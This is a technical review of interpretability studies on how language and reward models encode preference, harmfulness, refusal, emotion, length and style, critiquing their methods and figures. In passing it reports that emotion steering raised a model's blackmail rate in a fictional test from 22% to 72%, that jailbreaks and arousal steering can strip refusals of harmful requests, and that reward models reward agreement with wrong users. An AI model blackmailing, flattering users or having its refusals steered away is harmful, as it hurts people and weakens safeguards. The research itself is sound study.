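To test the second prediction, they removed the preference direction from every token's state while Gemma was choosing between tasks. Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. This held even at layer 23, where steering had its largest effect, so removing the direction too late doesn't explain the result. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 97% the same.

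This result could mean that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can still make it without this one, while removing a random direction may disturb several of them. Or removing any one direction from a space of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change for us to learn much from it.

The second reading fits badly with the control. If removing one direction were always too small a change to matter, removing a random direction would have had no effect either, but removing some of them changed up to a quarter of the choices. The control is also hard to explain under the first reading. A state's component along a random direction is typically only about 1.4% of the state's length (one divided by the square root of 5,376), yet steering with a random vector at up to 6% of the typical length had no effect. The difference may arise because the experimenters steered only the tokens of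 the two tasks but removed directions from every token, including the instructions for choosing. Until someone explains why removing random directions changes choices, the comparison with random directions is hard to interpret.

The 98–99% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. It shows that Gemma can make its usual choices without this direction, just as the models Maiya and colleagues studied could judge texts without the probes' directions. That is strong evidence against the simplest one-direction view, in which one line in activation space carries the whole preference. It's weaker evidence for a bundle, because the model could compute one overall value and store copies of it along several directions. Removing several directions at once would be a better test. If Gemma kept making its usual choices until the experimenters had removed the separate features for difficulty, harm and interest,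 a bundle would be more likely. Copies of one value would be more likely if Gemma stopped making those choices after the removal of a few directions that all predict utility on new topics.

Another experiment suggests that the model stores its choice in a different form from the value of each task. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, then on the same pair in reverse order. They replaced the first run's state at the token that closes the user's turn with the state from the second run, which flipped 84% of choices. When the first run used two unrelated tasks instead, the replacement still flipped 31%. Part of the copied state must therefore encode something like "choose the second one", regardless of what the second task is. By this stage the model has at least partly turned its preference into a decision, which may be another reason why it can do without the original direction.

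### Harmful and refused are different things

The strongest evidence for separate directions concerns whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it, two judgments that usually match. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied cases where they do not match, such as harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. By the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. So the model's states reflected harm first and then, a few tokens later, the decision to refuse. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, greatly weakened the refusal signal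 but left much of the harm signal.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it, so refusal alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

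Lu and colleagues' tasks lacked this kind of reversal, in which a negative judgment requires an affirmative answer. The result is hard to explain with a single axis running from approval to rejection. If adding the refusal direction only moved the request towards the bad end of such an axis, the model should also have judged the request more harmful.

The refusal direction may be superficial, though. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "No" is a real answer to the question, so a model that gives it hasn't refused to answer. The team replied that the direction may work by directly producing words associated with refusal. If so, the experiment separates a judgment of harm from a tendency to produce certain words, and doesn't show two different judgments. The harm judgment also seems to have several parts,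 since the team found that its direction can vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

### Emotions need more than one axis

Researchers can also use emotions to test whether good and bad form a single scale. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their method and repeats it on the base version of Gemma-2-27B. Claude writes 205,200 short stories about characters with these emotions, and the experimenter averages the model's activations over the stories for each emotion. The experimenter then subtracts the average over all emotions to get one vector per emotion, and removes from these vectors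 the directions along which activations vary strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues.

In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for about 27% of their variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how calm or agitated it is). The figures for Gemma were close, at 26.7% and 0.72 for valence and 13.4% and 0.67 for arousal. But Gemma's arousal result held only in later layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

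Valence is therefore the largest axis in both models, but nearly three quarters of the variation lies outside it. It accounts for almost the same share as Lu and colleagues' axis, but this is probably a coincidence, because one figure describes averages over stories and the other individual verdicts. Valence also doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant. In Gemma, it already correlated at 0.48 with human ratings in the fixed vectors that represent single tokens before any layer processes them.

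The emotion directions can also change behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which Claude could blackmail someone in a fictional company. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. The two emotions differ in both valence and arousal, so the result doesn't show which axis mattered.

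Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, derived vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, used the models' own ratings of the emotion names to find valence and arousal axes, and steered along each axis separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component alone matched valence well (0.89), but no single component matched arousal better than 0.54. Combining several components raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.87, though some improvement was certain with only 27 emotions to fit. A stricter test on 44,728 single words gave correlations of 0.71 for valence and just 0.23 for arousal.

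Even so, the weaker axis, arousal, controlled refusal most cleanly. Steering towards calm raised refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Steering towards agitation cut refusals of harmful requests on a second test from 87% to 5%, while random directions had no consistent effect. Arousal steering changed refusal this much while barely changing how positive the model's writing was. Sun and colleagues suggest that it affects refusal because typical words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different region of the valence–arousal plane from words of agreement. If so, arousal steering works by changing the model's vocabulary rather than its judgment of the request, much like the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues.

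An emotion direction also isn't necessarily a preference. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the directions in Claude are better described as representations of emotional concepts than as emotional states. For example, they point out that human emotions narrow attention and speed up decisions, and that nobody has shown a comparable change in how Claude processes information. Whether or not that is the right standard for emotion, the distinction matters for preference because a model can represent a sad story as sad and still choose to write it over a cheerful email. To find out whether the valence axis measures approval, an experimenter would have to compare the model's scores on it with the model's choices between tasks like these.

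### Directions that shift during a conversation

All of these methods assume that a direction found with one set of prompts keeps its meaning elsewhere. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues could steer. They asked it yes-or-no questions and supplied both possible answers. A probe trained on the states at the answer token learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It couldn't do this by detecting "yes", because "yes" was correct only half the time.

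They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, false answers now scored higher than true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. An obvious explanation is that both probes tracked which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true or ethical. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new factuality probe that included opposite-day examples. This required a direction on which true answers score higher even when the model is supposed to give false ones.

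This improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's turns made increasingly extreme claims about chakras and finally described the model as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones, and the model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, and the model still answered 95% of them correctly.

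Replaying a conversation written by another model had the same effect as having the model produce one itself. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories containing similar claims had much less effect. The shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one.

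Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which fits Gilg and colleagues' finding that the preference vector follows the current character. This would also explain why the opposite-day training wasn't enough, because someone playing opposite day still knows the true answers, while a character who believes in chakras does not. If so, the direction keeps one meaning, "true according to the current character", and only the model's position on particular topics changes. The stable scores for general science support this, since they would probably have changed too if the direction had lost its meaning.

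One steering experiment is harder to explain this way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer, and steering along it made the model more likely to answer "yes" on short prompts. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, it made "yes" more likely, as it had on short prompts. The factuality probe used a different token, so the two results may have different causes. But given the reversal, we can't assume that steering a model towards approval will work the same way in a long conversation as it did on the short prompts used to find the direction.

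## Separating a reward model's score into attributes

Reward models are easier to analyse than a language model's own choices because researchers can inspect or replace the readout that produces the score. Splitting the readout is informative only if one part predicts a quality such as humour better than the whole score does, and responds to that quality more than to others. Some researchers look for such parts without labelling any attributes, while others train a separate head for each named attribute.

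### Splitting the score without attribute labels

Luo and colleagues ran 550,000 preference pairs, labeled partly by people and partly by GPT-4, through a frozen reward model built on Gemma-2B. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's hidden state from the chosen reply's, and they used each principal component of these differences as a readout. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. For comparison, they trained an ordinary single head on the same hidden states.

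On RewardBench, the largest component was about as accurate overall as the trained head (0.735 against 0.733). On a second benchmark, which tests particular qualities, later components did much better than the trained head on humour (0.964 against 0.690) and user-friendliness (0.798 against 0.506).

The best of 100 heads was chosen using the test pairs themselves, which inflates its score. The heads were 50 components, each used with both signs, and the tests of individual qualities had just over 80 pairs each. If every head guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would typically get about 64% right and would exceed 68% about one time in 20. So chance alone doesn't explain the results for humour and user-friendliness.

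A stricter comparison assumes that 50 heads are all as good as the trained one and differ only by luck. The best of them would then reach about 80% on humour, well short of the actual 96.4%. On linguistic creativity, it would reach about 90%, slightly above the best component's actual 88.5% (the trained head reached 81.7%). Some of the reported gains could therefore be luck, but the gain on humour is too large to be explained this way.

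The components don't each correspond to a single quality. The component that did best on humour also tied for first on user-friendliness, and another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

### Why the derivation fails

As noted earlier, Luo and colleagues' argument for PCA assumes that the differences average zero, which leaves nothing to pull the readout in any direction. The argument also contains a sign error. They maximise the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood minus a penalty λ‖w‖², and approximate 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct for small scores. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

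cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This looks like the equation for a principal component. But c is the slope of 1 − σ(t) at zero, which is −¼, so the equation is really

Σw = −8λw

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive, so the only solution is w = 0, which is also the answer without the approximation. If the length of w is fixed at one instead, the same approximation gives the direction with the least variance, whereas PCA's first component is the direction with the most.

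With the average difference μ left in, and Σ now standing for the average of zzᵀ over the uncentred differences z, the trade-off described earlier between following μ and avoiding variation has the approximate solution

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ

PCA also makes almost no use of the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a pair changes z to −z but leaves zzᵀ the same. The labels affect the components only through the average, which PCA subtracts. The components therefore describe how replies differ, not which ones people prefer.

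The largest component probably matched the trained head because the frozen network was already a reward model. Its earlier training had separated good replies from bad ones, so their states may well have differed most along the reward direction it had already learned.

Luo and colleagues tested how much PCA itself contributes by comparing its components with random directions. For each quality, they combined 100 heads into one readout, weighting each head by its performance on just five labelled pairs. Average accuracy over the five qualities was 0.900 with PCA components and 0.714 with the trained head. Random directions reached 0.771 or 0.848, depending on how the team drew the random numbers, so 30–70% of the gain over the trained head didn't require PCA. The benefit of PCA was clearer in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model, where PCA components scored 0.796, random directions 0.630 and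 a trained head 0.746.

Another way to split the score is to use information about who made each choice. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divide each user's readout into a part common to the whole population and a part specific to that user. Their method recovered individual directions they had planted in synthetic data, and they then applied it to the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. The common part could still be a sum of many attributes.

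### Named heads and a gate

The best-known reward model with named attributes is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze a scalar reward model built on Llama-3 8B and fitted 19 linear heads to ratings of helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and other qualities from eight datasets. A small network, called the gate, uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to give each head a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Because they depend on the prompt, safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem.

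Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. To correct for this, the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This doesn't make the other attributes independent of one another. The reward is the sum of the adjusted scores, each multiplied by the gate's weight for that prompt, so ArmoRM in effect has a different readout for every prompt.

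ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar reward model that supplied its frozen network. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, while accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The new heads could only use information already in the hidden states, so training the network on a single score had not merged everything into one quantity. But the heads were also trained on 585,400 extra rated examples and the gate on about a million extra pairs, according to *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

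Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar head and a set of attribute heads together, letting both change the network they shared. With Gemma-2B and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the scalar head's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0 and the score from averaging the attribute heads from 55.8 to 65.4.

They also prove that the average attribute score r_m and the scalar score r_s satisfy

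r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε

for some constants c and ε. This seems to tie the attributes to overall quality, but it is a weak result. The proof assumes that hidden states have bounded length, so both scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two linear heads, even unrelated ones. The gains from joint training are better evidence of a link, although extra data could also have improved the network's representations of many separate attributes.

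### Five attributes from one encoding

ArmoRM's ratings come from datasets with different guidelines. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single set of 25 criteria, grouped into five attributes: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context and tone. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, scored 18,800 training replies from 1 to 5 on each attribute, and the average of the two scores became the training target.

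The team first fine-tuned Qwen3 as a scalar reward model on 95,017 preference pairs and then froze it. One run on a prompt and reply produces a long vector z, assembled from the hidden states of six layers, and head k computes

s_k = 1 + 4σ(w_k·z + b_k)

The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks. One of them contains 1,000 choices that experts in school subjects made between replies from educational apps.

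| Readout | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head from the fine-tuning stage | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| One probe, trained on the average of the five ratings | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Five probes, averaged | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| Five probes on Qwen3 without the fine-tuning | 64.68% | 66.00% |

The five heads beat the scalar head by 4.8 points in the smaller model and 5.6 in the larger one. But a single probe trained on the average rating achieves 96% of that gain in the smaller model and 81% in the larger one. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the new ratings and the richer input, not from keeping the attributes separate. The remaining difference could also arise because an average of five curved functions is more flexible than a single one.

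The last row shows that five probes on the original Qwen3 also beat the fine-tuned scalar head. Much of the information the probes use was therefore present before the preference training, as Galatolo and Beloucif found for human preference labels.

### Damaging one attribute at a time

To test whether the heads measure different things, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-4.1-flash write five worse versions of each of 200 good replies, each weakening a different attribute. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far each head's average score fell in the 4B model.

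| Edit damages | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In every row, the head for the damaged attribute fell the most. If all five heads measured the same overall impression on different scales, the same head would have fallen the most in every row. The size of the damage doesn't explain the pattern either, because the accuracy, coverage and fidelity edits had similar overall effects but each affected a different head most.

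However, the other heads' scores fell too, on average by 51–74% as much as the score for the damaged attribute. The columns show even more overlap. Unclear writing lowered the accuracy score by 0.63, about four times as much as the edits that damaged accuracy. Four of the five heads reacted more to the clarity edits than to damage to their own attribute. The clarity edits may have been more drastic, and a garbled reply does convey fewer facts. Still, someone using the accuracy head to look for errors would often find unclear writing instead.

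Heads can pass this test even if they are nearly identical. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents overall quality, the accuracy head has weights (1, 0.2), and the clarity head has weights (1, −0.2). The two directions have a cosine of 0.92. An error that moves the state by (−1, −0.5) lowers the accuracy score by 1.1 and the clarity score by 0.9. Muddled writing that moves it by (−1, 0.5) lowers accuracy by 0.9 and clarity by 1.1. The score for the damaged attribute falls more each time, although both heads mainly measure overall quality.

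Wang and colleagues subtracted from each of the five heads' scores the part that the other four predict. What remained correlated at 0.59 to 0.79 with the matching remainders in the ratings, so the heads have learned much of what distinguishes one rating from another. The five weight vectors also share a direction, which the team had to remove before plotting how the vectors differ. The team doesn't report the plain correlations between the heads, which would show how much the heads have in common.

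Some of that common direction could come from the halo effect in the two language models' ratings. Human ratings might have the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained people on two sets of school essays, and no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. But the estimates depended heavily on the method. Halo estimates for the same people ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

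### Which attributes a probe can read

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built the benchmark MRMBench to find out which attributes are readable in existing reward models. They freeze a reward model and, for each of six attributes, train a linear classifier on its final hidden state. In the easier version, the classifier chooses between two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

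Many models have exactly the same accuracies. For example, two small reward models built on different base models both scored 54.5% on harmlessness, 71.7% on helpfulness, 74.5% on correctness and 82.2% on verbosity. Classifiers that always chose the more common label would produce matching scores like these, so they are probably guessing rates, even where they look high. The table compares them with the results for URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of all the models.

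| Attribute | Probable accuracy from always guessing the same label | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 87.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Coherence | about 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Complexity | about 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Only harmlessness is clearly readable by this measure, but the hidden states may still encode the other attributes. If most replies are succinct, a classifier can rank them correctly by length and still label nearly all of them "succinct". The classifiers may also have been undertrained, since Huo and colleagues trained each one for only one pass through the data. ArmoRM had the opposite problem, because verbosity was present in almost all of its heads.

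Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model is for training. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, using two sizes of Llama, and used each to train the same chatbot with reinforcement learning. For every attribute, accuracy on the harder version of MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with how often the chatbot's replies won on that attribute. The average MRMBench score also predicted overall win rates better than RewardBench did (0.89 against 0.34).

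This is encouraging for choosing a reward model, but it is weak evidence about separate attributes. The ten models differed only in size and amount of data, and more of either would tend to improve everything at once. Showing that the attributes matter separately would require finding, for example, that accuracy on coherence predicts wins on coherence better than accuracy on harmlessness does.

### One overall impression or several features

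Giving attributes their own heads doesn't make their directions perpendicular. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, a scalar reward model of the same size. Every pair of directions overlapped in both models, with cosines from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. The test data always pair a better reply with a worse one, which alone would make the directions overlap somewhat.

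Skywork and ArmoRM differed more clearly in which layers contributed most to the score. In Skywork, any two attributes shared at least nine of their ten largest contributors, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. But the size of a part's contribution is a poor guide to how much the score depends on it. When Nadaf swapped activations between the better and worse replies, the parts that contributed most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most.

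People's judgments also seem to have a common part and separate parts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants' ratings of chatbots on seven attributes were strongly correlated, but participants who said an attribute was important to them gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that other people considered strong on it. This effect remained after the researchers removed the common part, but disappeared when they matched each priority with the wrong attribute.

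The same description fits the reward models best. Their heads capture more than one overall impression, because damage to an attribute affects its own head most and the heads track differences between the ratings. But the heads also overlap, since one kind of damage lowers all their scores substantially and using a single probe loses little accuracy.

The heads also don't show how the reward model produced its original scalar score. In ProbeRM, five probes that read only the final layer averaged 65.18% in the smaller model, almost four points more than the scalar head fitted during the network's preference training. So the attributes that a new head can read from a reward model may not be the ones that determined its score.

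## How helpfulness, harmlessness, length and style interfere inside reward models

Attribute heads can show what a reward model's hidden states contain, but not what happens when training has to fit conflicting preferences into one score. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied such a conflict in 54 reward models trained on HH-RLHF. From each of six base models, they trained one specialist on the helpfulness comparisons, another on the harmlessness comparisons and a mixed model on both, each with three random seeds. The base models are three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, and the largest has only 1.7 billion parameters.

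### What mixed training loses

The specialists learned crude and nearly opposite rules. The table shows their average accuracy at choosing the better of two replies, before and after ablating the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova associate with each specialist's objective.

| The better reply | Harmlessness specialist | After ablation | Helpfulness specialist | After ablation | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
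| Refuses a dangerous request | 96% | 72% | 0% | 14% | 42% |
| Refuses a harmful request (XSTest) | 99% | 71% | 12% | 27% | 86% |
| Answers a harmless request that sounds dangerous (XSTest) | 6% | 33% | 91% | 70% | 64% |

The conflict can be measured by "retention": of the comparisons that at least one specialist gets right, the share that the mixed model also gets right. Retention averages 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. The loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because when two specialists nearly always disagree, one of them must be right on almost every comparison, and retention is then close to plain accuracy. On the harmlessness tasks, the mixed models' accuracy is 61%.

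Comparing the mixed model with each specialist on that specialist's own tasks is more informative. Average accuracy on the harmlessness tasks falls from 71% for the specialist to 61% for the mixed model, but on the helpfulness tasks it falls only from 51% to 50%. The mixed model is much worse than the harmlessness specialist at preferring refusals of dangerous requests, but much better at recognising harmless requests. Part of the specialist's advantage therefore came from preferring refusals whatever the request.

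### Ablating and swapping neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over the texts for an objective and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness specialist's scores on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points, and the helpfulness specialist's scores on helpfulness tasks by 7. Each specialist also improved somewhat on the other's tasks, and they conclude that neurons for one objective often suppress the other.

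General damage to the models could be a simpler explanation for the results in the table. It would move scores towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing, by lowering those above chance and raising those below it, and all the specialists' scores did move towards 50%. The helpfulness specialist may have improved on refusals only because it had been wrong almost every time. The effect also varied widely between models. On harmlessness tasks, ablation lowered the harmlessness specialist's score by 24 points in the largest SmolLM2 but did not lower it in the largest GPT-2.

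About 50% of the neurons selected in either specialist were selected in both, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn in the same proportions from each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating either unshared group lowered it by at most 1.2. But with a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either unshared group, which may explain some of the difference.

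The shared neurons' activations were then copied from each specialist into the mixed model. A task scored +1 if both copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so the two copies agreed about as often as they disagreed. Almost all the evidence that the specialists push the mixed model in opposite directions therefore comes from the harmlessness tasks.

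### Shared neurons can carry separate directions

Tanwar and Atanasova infer that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. But two directions in activation space can use the same neurons and still be perpendicular. Suppose helpfulness lies along (1, 1) and harmlessness along (1, −1), so that a reply with helpfulness a and harmlessness b has the state (a + b, a − b). Both directions use the two neurons equally, but because they are perpendicular, a linear readout can recover either a or b without interference from the other.

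Ablating the first neuron leaves (0, a − b). This projects to a − b on the helpfulness direction and b − a on the harmlessness direction, so the ablation makes the two readings exact opposites, a conflict that the intact network didn't have.

The copying experiment has a similar weakness. The specialists are separate networks that give higher scores to opposite replies, so copying any neurons that carry those scores into a third network should push it in opposite directions. This could happen even if the mixed model represented helpfulness and harmlessness along perpendicular directions.

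Selecting neurons by average activation is also a problem because some neurons may be active on almost any text, and both specialists would inherit these from the same base model. The random control matches the layers but not this general activity. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that activations differ very little between chosen and rejected replies, and conclude that mostly the same neurons process both. But a neuron that is equally active on both replies contributes little to the choice between them. Repeating the selection on unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, would show how much of the overlap is specific to preference.

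*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an earlier study of language models, has a better control because it compared neurons across models trained on several kinds of preference. Safety and helpfulness neurons correlated strongly with each other but much less with those for the other preferences, whereas general activity alone should have produced high correlations among all of them. Copying the shared neurons from helpfulness-trained models into safety-trained models made the safety-trained models more helpful and less safe. The sharing is therefore probably real, but perpendicular directions in the same neurons could still explain it.

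The single-attribute edits described earlier would test this directly. If safety edits and helpfulness edits shifted the mixed model's states in perpendicular directions, the two objectives would be separate, even if they shared many neurons.

### Length depends on how it is measured

Length and style are easier to test because an experimenter can change them while keeping the answer the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong and a correct answer to school maths problems. The correct answer was either about as long as the wrong one or rewritten to be much longer. They then subtracted the average state for concise answers from the average for verbose ones and removed the resulting direction from the final hidden state. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

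| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, relied on length, and without the length direction it did no better than chance. The four newer models penalise verbosity, probably because their developers tried to remove the older length bias. Some of the penalty could also come from mistakes that the rewriting model introduced.

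Whether a reward model favours or penalises longer replies depends on the test. AllenAI's model lost 25 points on verbose maths answers, but its scores rose with length across the varied replies in RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.37). Longer replies in RewardBench 2 may contain more useful information, while the maths rewrites mostly add words. "Length" therefore mixes at least two properties that a reward model can treat differently.

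In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. At least on the short questions in these tests, a strong preference for lists is a poor example of a reward model departing from human judgment.

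### What it costs to remove a bias

Removing Fein and colleagues' length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty left accuracy at 70.1%. After one round of removing the length direction, a new classifier could usually tell verbose from concise answers only slightly better than chance, but in the smallest Skywork model it still ranked them correctly 77% of the time. Length is therefore a better candidate than overall preference for a single removable direction, though not in every model.

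Agreement with the user is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong guess to questions the reward model otherwise got right, and the model then favoured the guess 24–63% of the time. They found and removed a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this cut the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong guesses from 50% to 36%. But it also cut agreement with users who were right, from 83% to 37%, on questions the model had got wrong.

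They conclude that agreement bias is too complex for a linear correction. Agreement may instead have a direction whose proper weight depends on whether the user is right. A user's guess is useful evidence when the model doesn't know the answer, so removing all sensitivity to the guess would remove that evidence as well as the flattery.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the hidden states alone and change only the readout w. For each attribute, they learn a coordinate z that tracks it and compute C, the covariance between z and the hidden state. The edited readout is

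w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

This formula leaves out a tiny constant in the denominator. The covariance between the edited score and z is w′·C = (1 − λ) w·C, so at λ = 1 the score no longer correlates with the attribute in the data used for the edit.

This edit can remove more than a bias. Suppose correctness lies along (1, 0) and length along (0, 1), each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The readout (1, 0) scores only correctness, but its scores correlate with length because correct replies tend to be longer. C for length is (0.5, 1), so with λ = 1 the edit changes the readout to (0.8, −0.4), which penalises length even though the original readout gave it no weight.

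On a test built from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with what people chose, combining several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%. On average, the edited models no longer score the preferred style above the response people chose, but their accuracy is close to chance. A single edit gained 15.7 points using C, but only 0.4 points using the attribute's direction from the learned dictionary. This suggests that the edit works by removing a set of correlated features, not one isolated feature for each attribute.

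In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show that correcting for length can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. They tested an existing method that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the score. In a reward model called FsfairX, overall accuracy stayed at 71%, but accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style and fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where it had the richer style.

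Their own method replaces the activations of neurons that track length, paragraphs, exclamation marks and other surface properties with median values. It edits fewer than 2% of neurons, mostly in early layers. It avoids this trade-off but has little effect. FsfairX's accuracy on the pairs where the correct answer is plainer fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The network may carry the same information in other neurons.

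Successfully correcting one bias in a reward can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on length during reinforcement learning shortened a chatbot's replies from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty probably discouraged hedging because expressing doubt takes extra words. Measuring the reward model's benchmark accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it appears only after a chatbot has learned to raise the new score.

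### Data, capacity or objective

This interference can come from the training data, the network's limited capacity or the training objective, and each calls for a different remedy. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to counter correlations in the data by fine-tuning reward models on extra pairs in which one reply exaggerated a property, such as length, and always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their overall performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The data therefore explain some of the bias, but this training may also have taught the models to penalise the properties instead of judging them separately.

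Limited capacity could also force features to overlap, and Tanwar and Atanasova's results offer some support for this. From smallest to largest, the mixed SmolLM2 models scored 6.1, 4.0 and 1.0 points below the average of their two specialists on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons. If this trend continues, the conflict could be minor in today's much larger reward models. But the three GPT-2 sizes showed no such trend, with gaps of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points. Larger models are also better at understanding requests, so the SmolLM2 trend may not be due to extra room for features.

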